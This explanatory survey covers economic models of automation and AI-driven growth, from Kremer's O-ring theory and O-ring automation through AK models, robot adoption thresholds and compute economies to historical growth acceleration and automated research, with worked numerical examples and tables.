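Jones and Tonetti take the idea of a weak link partly from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 paper, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Thousands of the shuttle's components worked, but one minor part, an O-ring, failed in the cold (Collins 2013, *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*).

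In Kremer's model, a product requires n tasks, and each has a quality q between zero and one, which can stand for the chance that someone does it properly. The qualities multiply:

output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n

where B is the output if nothing goes wrong. With ten tasks at a quality of 0.99, the firm gets 90% of the possible output. At 0.9 it gets only 35%, and if one task fails completely it gets nothing. Hiring more people for a task doesn't help if all of them are careless.

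Improving one task raises output more when the other tasks are done well. If the other nine tasks are at a quality of 0.99, raising one task from 0.9 to 1 adds 9% of maximum output, but if they are at 0.9, it adds only 4%. Firms with good workers therefore gain the most from hiring another good worker, so people of similar skill end up working together. Kremer used this to explain why modest differences in skill between countries could accompany very large differences in income.

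Output has a ceiling here because quality can't go above one, which is a different reason from the one in Jones and Tonetti's model. Multiplying the tasks together is the Cobb–Douglas case, which sets no ceiling by itself. If people already do a task properly 90% of the time, even a perfect machine raises output by only 11%.

### O-ring automation

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a single job. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and output depends on the qualities of those tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the time saved on the others. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

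Suppose a worker has nine hours to divide among three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Unlike Kremer's measure of quality, this one has no upper limit. The job's value is the product of the three qualities, so a worker who spends three hours on each task produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of six.

| Tasks done by machine | Value of the job | Value added by one more hour of work |
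|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 10 |
| One | 121.5 | 28.5 |
| Two | 324 | 36 |
| All three | 216 | 0 |

If the worker went home three hours early after the first task was automated, the job would be worth only 54. Spending those hours on the other two tasks more than doubles that value. Automating the third task lowers the value of the job, because a person who spends all nine hours on one task does it better than the machine. Until machines reach a quality of nine, the firm gains by keeping the worker, whose time has become more valuable with each task automated.

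Now suppose each machine costs 120. The firm is left with 27 if it buys no machines, 1.5 if it buys one, and 84 if it buys two. It will therefore buy both or neither, and a slight fall in the price could make it automate two tasks at once. In the standard task model, a firm compares the cost of a machine with the cost of labour one task at a time, and automation spreads smoothly as machines improve. Workers move to the remaining tasks in that model too, but they supply more of them across the whole economy, whereas in Gans and Goldfarb's model the same worker does the rest of the same job better.

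Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when an occupation's tasks are complements, the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many people machines will displace. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy. Better and cheaper legal work may attract more clients. If it doesn't, fewer lawyers will do the remaining work. The theory alone doesn't determine which will happen.

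Freed time does not always help. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, starts from the observation that doing one task can make a person better at related ones. Workers may then keep doing some tasks that a machine could do so that they stay good at the rest. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output, and automating the remainder adds more. This theory and Gans and Goldfarb's both predict that gains arrive in lumps, but the first machine helps by freeing up time only in theirs.

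Radiology is the best-known case so far. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them, on higher pay. Jones attributes this to weak links, since radiologists do much more than read scans. Growing demand for scans could also explain it. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does every task in the job.

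## What happens if machines can do every task in production?

In Solow's model, each extra machine adds less output than the last because a fixed number of workers has to run them all. If machines can do every task, including building and running other machines, then doubling the number of machines doubles output, and an economy can keep growing just by investing.

### Machines that build machines

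Trammell and Korinek begin with the extreme case in which machines and people are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

Here B is what one worker produces in a year and A is what one unit of capital produces. Since people can invest output in more machines, A is also the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. As before, people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out, so capital grows at sY/K − δ. As machines accumulate, BL becomes negligible beside AK, Y/K approaches A, and in the long run

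growth = sA − δ

Economists call this an AK model, where A is the value of a machine's yearly output divided by the value of the machine. If A is fixed, growth is steady and needs no technical progress. If 20% of output is saved and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows 15% a year when A is 1 and 5% when A is a half. It doesn't grow when A is a quarter, because all saving then goes to replacing worn-out machines. Full automation therefore leads to fast growth only if machines also produce their own value in output quickly.

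If A rises, so does the growth rate. The table compares growth when A stays at 1 with growth when A starts at 1 and rises by 2% a year. Both cases assume that labour's contribution is already small enough to ignore. Growth rates are continuously compounded, and those in the second case include 2 percentage points from improvements in existing machines.

| Year | Growth, A fixed | Output, A fixed | Growth, A rising | Output, A rising |
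|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 1 | 17% | 1 |
| 10 | 15% | 4.5 | 21% | 6.8 |
| 20 | 15% | 20 | 27% | 75 |
| 30 | 15% | 90 | 33% | 1,500 |

With a fixed A, the economy grows very fast by today's standards, but its growth is not explosive in either sense because the rate never rises and never reaches 30%. With A rising, growth passes 30% in year 25 and keeps increasing, so this is a Type I explosion. A singularity requires A to rise with output, as it does when machines learn from data in the model of Farboodi and colleagues.

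*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that, in the early stages, robots could earn enough in six months to double their stock if their owners reinvested everything. That would put A at about 2, and growth at 35% with the saving and wear assumed above. The return might well fall once robots stopped being scarce. The paper also notes that duckweed can double its mass in less than 48 hours, so physics allows very fast reproduction, though making robots, unlike growing duckweed, requires chip factories.

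An economy in this regime can usually be recognised by labour's falling share of income. If workers earn two-thirds of income at the start and A is fixed at 1, their share falls to 13% after ten years and below 3% after twenty. Trammell and Korinek credit Mookherjee and Ray with an exception, in which machines can build machines unaided but making consumer goods still takes people, who combine with capital in Cobb–Douglas form. If capital grows at 15% a year and has a weight of a third, consumption grows at 5%, while labour keeps two-thirds of the income from consumer goods. If people and machines are instead complements in making those goods, consumption can grow only as fast as labour improves, however many machines there are.

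### Would people save enough?

People this rich might decide to save less. If A is fixed, halving the saving rate from 20% to 10% cuts growth from 15% to 5%. If A rises by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years and makes up for the halving, so the lower saving rate only delays the acceleration. To prevent acceleration, the saving rate would have to keep falling forever, about as fast as A rises.

Trammell and Korinek argue that this is unlikely because the return on saving rises with A. In the standard theory, people postpone consumption when the return outweighs their impatience and their dislike of consuming much more in one year than in another. If the return rises without limit, they choose to have their consumption grow ever faster, which requires investment. The argument fails only if people's willingness to postpone consumption falls fast enough as they get richer.

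The shift of income from workers to owners could raise or lower saving. People who live off capital currently save more of their income than people who live off wages, so the shift could raise saving and help growth. But some models assume that retirees own most of the capital and want to spend it, which would lower saving.

### When costly robots begin to pay

So far, machines that can do everything have simply appeared. Trammell and Korinek also show how rising wages could bring them into use, even if nobody ever makes a better robot. In this version, capital can take the form of equipment, E, or of robots, R:

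Y = A E^α (L + θR)^(1−α), with E + R = K

A now stands for general technology again. One unit of capital in the form of robots does the work of θ people, so a robot that replaces one person costs 1/θ. Suppose there are no robots yet. Turning a unit of equipment into robots sacrifices αY/K of output, and the extra labour adds θ(1−α)Y/L. The switch pays once

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1−α)

When α is a third, the last fraction is a half, so robots are worth buying once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. If a robot able to do any job costs $10 million and each worker has $250,000 of capital, capital per worker has to rise twentyfold, which takes 150 years at 2% a year. Wages rise along with capital per worker while the robot's price stays the same, so using the robot eventually becomes cheaper than hiring a worker. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect full automation at some point,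 as long as such machines can be built at some price, however high.

Growth can take a long time to accelerate after robots become profitable. It does not jump at that point, because a robot and a worker then cost the same. Past the threshold, output is proportional to A(K + L/θ), so each worker counts as a fixed amount of capital. With the round numbers that gave 2% growth in Solow's model (a 21% saving rate, 5% depreciation and 1.3% TFP growth) and a constant workforce and θ, growth reaches only 2.9% fifty years after robots first become profitable, and 5.7% after a century. Labour's share falls from 67% to 40% after fifty years and to about 10% after a century. In this case, the change of regime would be noticeable in labour's share decades before it was noticeable in GDP.

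The transition is much faster if robots get cheaper. In the 2001 working paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson assumed that the price of computers would keep halving every two years. In the model, computers take over jobs as their price falls relative to wages, starting with the jobs where people have the smallest advantage, so there is no single date at which machine intelligence is invented. If that advantage is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th, computers could go from doing a quarter of jobs to three-quarters in four years, provided that output per person grew by an average of 22% a year over that period.

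In Hanson's simplest version, the world economy goes from growing at 4.3% a year, population growth included, to growing at 45%. Its doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. The arithmetic is

before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.52) = 4.3%

after: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.77) = 45%

The 1% is general technical progress, the 1.5% is population growth, and the 34.7% is the continuous yearly rate at which computer prices fall. Computers start with a weight of 0.02 in production and then take over labour's 0.25. The number subtracted from one in each denominator is the combined weight of the inputs that investment can expand, so it rises when computers take over labour's weight.

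Most of the acceleration comes from the assumption that computers keep getting cheaper. If their price never fell, the same formula would give an increase from 2.9% to only 4.3%. Hanson called the estimates conservative, partly because they hold the pace of technical progress fixed, but their assumption about computer prices is far from conservative.

Hanson also modeled a case in which people keep some jobs, for example because customers value human service. If those jobs have a weight of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. The slowdown is this small because Hanson's formula sets σ equal to one. With a lower σ, the same jobs would slow growth far more.

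### Restrepo's compute economy

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a linear equation like Trammell and Korinek's without assuming that people and machines are substitutes in the economy as a whole. Restrepo starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute, though that amount may be too large to be worth using. For physical work, "compute" means a bundle of computing and energy that also runs the machinery. The total amount of compute, Q, grows without limit.

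Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if, when people and machines do only a fixed amount of it, either output cannot grow indefinitely or the work's marginal value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays reasonable. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, crafts, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

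Machines eventually take over all bottleneck work. If only people could do one bottleneck task, its value would rise as the output of other tasks grew, until even a very expensive machine was worth running. Supplementary work may stay with people permanently because its value never gets that high.

A small example shows why output becomes linear. Suppose a product needs one unit each of an easy task and a hard task, and neither can replace the other at all, so σ is zero. Replacing a worker takes one unit of compute in the easy task and 100 in the hard one. Ten workers all do the hard task, where they save the most compute. Ten units of compute are enough to match them in the easy task, which gives an output of ten. From there on, every further unit of output takes 101 units of compute, so

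output = (Q + 1,000)/101

The 1,000 is the compute needed to replace the ten workers. When Q reaches 100,000, output is 1,000 and the workers account for 1% of it. Complementarity does not cap output here because compute can do both tasks.

In general, if H is the compute needed to replace the whole workforce, and all work is a bottleneck, output settles at

Y = a(Q + H)

where a is the output from one unit of compute. Any supplementary work left to people adds a term that stays bounded. Since H is fixed, output ends up growing at the same rate as Q, and labour's share goes to zero. If compute grows at 30% a year forever, so does output, which meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth but not the theorists' definition. For the growth rate to keep rising, the growth rate of compute has to keep rising too. (Restrepo also considers automated research, which a later section covers.)

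So AGI need not cause explosive growth, but this conclusion depends on where the compute comes from, and Restrepo takes its growth path as given. The figures in the paper imply that the world's computing capacity grew by about 29% a year between 1980 and 2007. More recently, according to Trammell and Korinek, the computing power of Nvidia's chips in use has doubled about every ten months, which is growth of 130% a year. Output could not simply grow at that rate too. Compute can grow so fast now partly because spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US GDP, so it can rise greatly without much effect on the rest of the economy. Once compute produces nearly everything, it can grow only as fast as the economy can make it.

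Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) warn in *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's chapter, that taking the growth of compute as given hides what may be the most important part of the story. The performance of microprocessors per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. (Putting 8% into Hanson's formula gives growth of about 14% instead of 45%.) Graphics chips have kept improving for longer. Thompson and colleagues show that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold increase. But progress in both hardware and algorithms has limits. If the cost of automating a task falls too slowly, firms may keep employing people and never buy more compute, and the economy could then settle at a finite amount of it.

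The way to deal with this objection is to let people buy compute out of savings. If a unit of compute costs p, then in the long run

growth = sa/p − δ

which is the AK model again. Growth is steady if the price of compute is constant and accelerates if the price keeps falling. If a/p is too low, the economy cannot even replace the computers that wear out. So growth may turn out slower than Restrepo's premise suggests, as Thompson and colleagues fear, but it could also be explosive without anyone assuming explosive growth in compute.

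Thompson and colleagues also question whether machines could ever supply some kinds of work, such as professional sport, where people value the human effort itself. They think the result about growth would still hold if people kept doing that work, as long as machines could do enough other tasks for output to keep rising. Their other concern is that doubling labour and compute might not double what people value, because production may need other inputs, such as rare minerals, and because people want different things as they get richer.

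Restrepo's chapter partly answers this. He argues that an AI therapist without a human touch might make up for it by being always available and never tired, so the missing touch means only that the work takes more compute. He also argues that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Neither argument covers where the compute comes from, and the published model still takes the growth of compute as given.

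These results also assume that no essential task requires infinite compute to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops this assumption for physical work, because seeing, balancing and handling objects take far more computation than their ease for people suggests. If cognitive and physical work each have a weight of a half and machines can never do the physical half, compute growth of 20% a year adds only 10 percentage points to output growth, and labour keeps half of all income. This is a generous case because it again sets σ equal to one. Bara's numerical example is less favourable to human workers, because a very large but finite compute requirement only delays full automation. The physical task takes ten million times as much compute as the cognitive one, but steady growth in compute still automates it after 92 years, compared with 11.5 years for the cognitive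 task.

### How hard are the hardest tasks?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, leave open whether machines will ever be able to do every task. By tasks they mean small operations, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, rather than the broader duties in a job description. New jobs recombine these tasks, so inventing jobs doesn't add tasks. Each task has a level of difficulty, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs for it. In their model, the hardest level that machines can manage rises exponentially, as chip performance has.

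The outcome then depends on how many tasks lie at each level of difficulty. If there is a long tail of ever harder tasks (a Pareto distribution), machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year and never finish, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. If difficulty has an upper limit, machines reach it on a definite date. Korinek and Suh expect a limit because the human brain has finite computing capacity. Even so, a society could reserve some tasks for people by deciding to keep priests and judges human.

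They simulate four scenarios. In all of them, σ is ½, machines already do 61% of tasks, and automation is the only form of technical progress. The 20-year and 5-year timelines come from a forecast Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023.

| Scenario | Automation | Output growth | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | About 2% a year | Share declines slightly |
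| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Settles at 18% a year | Wages collapse before the last task |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Takes off sooner, then 18% | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Later limited by the slow tail | Wages collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

At 18% a year, output doubles about every four years. This rate is constant, so neither AGI scenario is explosive in the long run. If AGI arrives sooner, growth takes off earlier, but the final rate is no higher. In the last scenario, the tail shrinks by 1% a year, so growth should eventually return to about 2%, by the formula x/(1−σ).

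The 18% growth rate comes from the return on machines. A unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, of which 0.10 covers wear and 0.04 compensates for impatience. Dividing the remaining 0.36 by 2, which measures people's dislike of uneven consumption, gives 0.18. To grow this fast, households have to invest 56% of output. If they saved only 20%, investment would just replace worn-out machines (0.20 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0), and the economy would not grow even with full automation. The simulated boom therefore depends on households saving 56%, which is a lot to expect, although the theory of saving described above predicts that people save much more when returns are this high.

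Wages collapse before the last task goes because of a threshold that does not depend on σ. Labour is scarce only while

K/L > β/(1−β)

where β is the share of tasks that machines can do. The simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker. If that never changed, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. There would then be more workers than the remaining human tasks needed, and the extra ones would have to compete with machines. Output would become A(K + L), the linear form again, with 18% of tasks still beyond any machine. Investment raises K/L and so moves the threshold up, which is how workers recover in the fourth scenario.

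Growth can therefore be fast even if some tasks always remain for humans. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, once people automate more than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, the supply of machines limits growth, and output ends up growing at 18% a year, the same rate as under full automation. Labour's share of output can still fall towards zero while wages rise quickly. At an automation rate of 12%, for example, their formula gives wage growth of 12% a year, but output grows by 18%.

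## Did growth accelerate in the past, and could machines restart the process?

In today's economies, investment can produce more machines but not more workers, so replacing workers with machines matters a great deal for growth. For most of history, investment also produced more workers. A better plough or a new crop fed more people, and more people came up with more ideas. Davidson argues that this feedback loop sped up growth for about 10,000 years and broke in the late nineteenth century, and that AI could restart it. World output growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, and another tenfold rise would take it to 30%.

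### People and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put the loop into equations in the same year as the O-ring theory. Let P be the population, and let land, which is fixed at one unit, have a weight of m in production:

Y = A P^(1−m)

Income per person is then A/P^m, which falls as people crowd onto the land. Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people, not richer ones. If m is a third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people. In general,

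growth of P = (1/m) × growth of A

Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use the invention. If h measures how inventive people are, then

growth of A = hP

growth of P = (h/m) × P

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. This is the singularity equation from the first section, with φ equal to one.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. Population grew about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. Three other sets of estimates gave similar results. If that pattern had continued, the population would have become infinite about 190 years after it reached one billion, which happened soon after 1800. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two fellow engineers made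 the same kind of extrapolation, presumably as a joke, and predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. David Roodman, then a colleague of Davidson's, notes in an article for Open Philanthropy that population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

The correlation doesn't show that larger populations produced more ideas, since technology might have accelerated for some other reason and population followed. Kremer therefore looked at regions that had lost contact with each other. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Columbus sailed.

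| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 (its people had died out) |

The five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by area. The Americas had cities and calendars, Australia had boomerangs, and the Tasmanians had lost even the bone tools their ancestors made. The chance of the two orders matching by luck is 1 in 120. But five regions is a small sample, and a large landmass has other advantages, such as more plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the ranking better than the population densities. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted about a sixth of the actual density of the Americas.

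### Why doubling everything more than doubles output

The loop accelerates growth because any number of people can use an idea at once, a point Davidson takes from the economist Paul Romer. If an economy built a copy of every factory and staffed the copies with equally good workers, output would double, because the new factories could use the existing designs. If the designs also became twice as productive, output would quadruple.

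In Roodman's numerical example in the Open Philanthropy article, an economy starts with one unit each of technology, labour, capital and skills, and produces one unit of output. Each generation, it increases every input by the number of units it produces. Output goes from 1 to 4 to 36, and would be 1,764 in the next generation. If technology stayed fixed, output would only double each generation.

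The example assumes that ideas never get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu drop that assumption. In their version, with the letters changed to match earlier sections,

Y = A K^w

growth of A = R^λ / A^d

K now stands for all accumulable inputs (those that people can increase by investing output), and w is their combined weight. R is spending on research, λ measures how strongly extra spending speeds up research, and d measures how strongly past discoveries slow it down.

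Suppose output rises by 1% and people spend the extra in the usual proportions. The accumulable inputs eventually rise by 1%, which adds w% to output. Research spending also rises by 1%. Technology then grows faster for a while, until A is λ/d % higher and research is as hard as the extra spending can manage. The original 1% has therefore produced a further (w + λ/d)%. If

w + λ/d > 1

each round is larger than the last, and growth explodes. If the sum is below one, each round is smaller, and growth fades unless something from outside keeps it going.

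Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/d to be about 0.32, from an estimate for the United States by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Growth then explodes if w is above 0.68. With illustrative weights of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, the same condition covers all three periods in Davidson's story:

| Period | Inputs that grow with output | w | w + λ/d | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
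| Until about 1880 | Labour and capital | 0.9 | 1.22 | Accelerates |
| Since about 1880 | Capital | 0.3 | 0.62 | Follows population growth |
| If machines replace labour | Capital, including machine workers | 0.9 | 1.22 | Accelerates |

Using a modern American estimate for the Stone Age is questionable, but λ/d could fall to 0.1 before the result in the first row changed. The result in the middle row is less secure if people can keep investing in skills, because moving half of labour's weight to skills that grow with output would raise the sum to 0.92.

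### The demographic transition

The change around 1880 was the demographic transition, when families in rich countries began to have fewer children even as incomes rose. Higher output then made people richer and better educated rather than more numerous. The rest of the world followed later. Worldwide, women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s.

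Kremer's full model includes this turn. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, incomes start to rise, and Kremer assumes that people above a certain income choose smaller families.

Labour can still grow after the transition, but at a rate that doesn't depend on output. With the weights in the table,

growth of output = (0.3 + 0.32) × growth of output + 0.6 × population growth

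growth of output = 1.6 × population growth

This growth is steady, but it stops if the population stops growing. With population growth of 1% a year, output per person grows by 0.6% a year, well below the 2% seen in the United States. Defenders of such theories attribute much of the difference to more schooling and a rising share of people working in research, neither of which can continue forever.

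### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

Historical output data can be read in two ways. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the past two million years as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. He fitted this pattern to estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long, with newer figures for the earliest populations.

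| Mode | Time for output to double | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single curve of accelerating growth. If another mode followed and growth sped up by as much as before, output would double every one to three weeks.

That forecast rests on very few jumps, and the industrial row has not held up well. If industry was only halfway to dominance in 2020, growth should have been about 5.5% a year by then. World output in fact doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. (De Long's data count new and better goods more generously, which explains perhaps 0.7 points of the gap.)

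Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one continuous process instead, using world output from 10,000 BC to 2019:

growth of Y = cY^B − δ + random shocks

The shocks represent events like the Black Death, and their effects last because a smaller economy grows more slowly. B, like φ in the singularity equation, measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), which means the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. Almost all the simulations run forward from 2019 reach infinite output, with a median date of 2047.

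Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, perhaps in both directions. In a version of the model where production uses up natural resources, the take-off turns into a collapse.

The date also deserves little weight. By the formula in the first section, a singularity 28 years away with φ at 0.55 requires growth to be about 6.5% a year already, roughly twice the actual rate in 2019. Starting from 3% moves the date to about 2080. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the date also depends on which centuries one extrapolates from. Extrapolating from AD 500 to 1000 gives about 2100, while using 1300 to 1950 gives the late twentieth century.

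### Guesswork in the data

Population figures for early history are estimates, since nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC. Kremer and Roodman both use figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Income figures are even less reliable. Roodman assumes $400 per person in 10,000 BC and, for most dates before 1500, fills the gaps by assuming that income rose in step with population. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson also calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor".

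Still, the overall acceleration is not in doubt. In the estimates, population grows by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1. If the true starting population was a tenth of the estimate, the rate becomes 0.06%, still far below the 2% of the 1960s. Kremer adds that random errors should hide the pattern rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. When Roodman raised or lowered the early figures by the full margin of uncertainty, the median date moved by only three or four years.

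It is much harder to tell from the data whether growth accelerated smoothly. Most economists who study the very long run emphasize a single break around the Industrial Revolution, and Roodman's results partly support them. When he fits his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 is also surprisingly high. When he fits the model to income per person instead of total output, the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BC, so the model clearly fails to capture how suddenly living standards took off. Kremer tested for a break in 1800 and found one when the data stopped in 1960, but not in the full sample.

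But a single break in the eighteenth century can't explain why population was already growing twice as fast between AD 1 and 1600 as in the ten millennia before. Davidson concludes that the loop probably mattered but doesn't fully explain the acceleration. He also points out that someone who believes growth rose in jumps still needs a reason to think there won't be another.

### A century and a half of steady growth

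If growth feeds on itself, the last 150 years are hard to explain. Roodman's model predicts faster growth than the world has had since 1960. Davidson answers that growth had already stopped feeding on itself, so these years are not evidence about what happens when it does.

This explains why growth stopped accelerating, but it explains less well why growth then held steady. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person hardly changed. Horii (2023) observes in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that other theories typically need one parameter to take an exact value, which detailed data do not confirm. Davidson considers one exception, in which growth stays constant because new firms spread research ever more thinly, but it implies that firms multiply faster than people.

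Davidson puts about 75% probability on theories that tie growth to the number of researchers. These theories predict that growth will slow as population levels off, unless machines take over research as well. The period of steady growth could therefore be temporary, ending in either a slowdown or an acceleration.

Few economists expected an acceleration when Davidson wrote. In the survey he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the experts saw only twentieth-century data in the survey, which had no questions about explosive growth or AI.

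### Machines in place of people

In Davidson's new loop, more ideas raise output, higher output supports more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. The loop requires machines that can replace people in research as well as in production. The next section considers how complete that replacement must be.

The new loop could turn much faster than the old one, because a child takes some twenty years to become a worker and a computer doesn't. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a machine worker is cheap enough for 30% growth, even with no new ideas, if it costs less than

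$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. This is roughly their estimate of the cost of hardware that matches the computing power of a human brain, though the estimate is very uncertain and assumes software as efficient as the brain.

We can't tell from history when such machines will arrive. Roodman's date of 2047 is extrapolated from centuries when more output still led to more people, so it is not a forecast of AI. The historical case is only that growth should accelerate again, for the same reason as before, if machines come to replace labour almost completely. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth will happen by 2100. Their main doubts include regulation and scarce inputs such as land and energy.

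## What happens if research is automated too?

Davidson's new loop runs through research, so its strength depends on how much of research machines can do and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Economists describe research with an ideas production function, which gives the rate of discovery for any amount of research effort. Aghion and colleagues use

dA/dt = A^φ × R

Here A is technology, R is research effort, and φ measures how much past ideas help people find new ones. Dividing by A gives

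growth of A = R / A^(1−φ)

so 1−φ is d from the previous section. If φ equals one, steady effort produces steady growth. If φ is below one, growth continues only as long as research effort keeps rising. (If R rises in proportion to A, the first equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1+φ), the singularity equation from the first section.)

### Research as a set of tasks

Research also consists of tasks, such as finding papers, ordering supplies, running experiments and analysing data. Aghion and colleagues combine these tasks with the CES formula. Machines do a fraction β of them and S researchers do the rest. When σ is below one and machines are plentiful, the researchers limit R, which is then proportional to CS. As in production, C is (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)).

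Suppose machines go from doing half of research tasks to three-quarters, and then automation stops. At σ = ½ this quadruples C, which has the same effect as hiring three more researchers for each existing one. If φ is −2, roughly what the estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies, and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows at 1% a year before the change. Its growth rate then jumps to 4%, falls to 2.3% after ten years and 1.2% after fifty, and eventually returns to 1%. Technology ends up 59% more advanced than it would have been. The growth rate stays higher only if φ equals one.

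Automation that continues has a lasting effect. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining research tasks each year, C grows at x/(1−σ). Technology can grow at a constant rate only if CS grows as fast as A^(1−φ), which means

(1−φ) × growth of A = x/(1−σ) + growth of S

growth of A = [x/(1−σ) + growth of S] / (1−φ)

With x at 1% and both σ and φ at ½, a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth of 4% a year, because they spend more and more time on each task not yet automated.

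The formula holds only while machines stay plentiful. In this model people still produce all the goods (Y = AL), so with a fixed population the stock of machines grows only as fast as technology. That is fast enough to keep machines plentiful if φ is positive. But if φ is −2, the formula gives technology growth of 0.67% a year while C grows at 2%, so machines eventually become the scarce input. From then on, automating more research tasks adds little, and growth approaches what it would be if machines did all the research.

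### When machines do all the research

Once machines do every research task, R is simply the capital stock K. If people save a fraction s of output and nothing wears out, then

growth of A = K / A^(1−φ)

growth of K = sL × A/K

These two equations describe Davidson's loop. Multiplying the two growth rates together gives sL × A^φ, which rises with A if φ is positive. Ideas must also end up growing faster than capital. If they grew at the same rate, A/K would be constant and so would the growth of capital, but the growth of ideas would keep rising, which is a contradiction. The growth of A is therefore larger than the square root of the product:

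growth of A > √(sL) × A^(φ/2)

Even if the two sides were equal, this would be the singularity equation with φ/2 in place of φ. Output therefore becomes infinite at a finite date, although people still make all the goods.

If φ is zero, the same loop produces steady growth, and if φ is negative, growth slows. So automating research causes a singularity in this model only if d is below one. Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimate of d by Bloom and colleagues is nearer three. On that estimate, automating research alone would not sustain even steady growth with a constant population. With a growing population, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows by 1%. Letting capital help to produce goods doesn't change the conclusion, because Erdil and Besiroglu's sum from the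 previous section is then 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62, well below one.

Those estimates come from human researchers, though, and φ might be higher for machines. Ideas get harder to find partly because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, and an AI system could master far more of what is already known. Another reason is that people find the easy ideas first. Aghion and colleagues compare this problem to fishing, where AI might help the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond".

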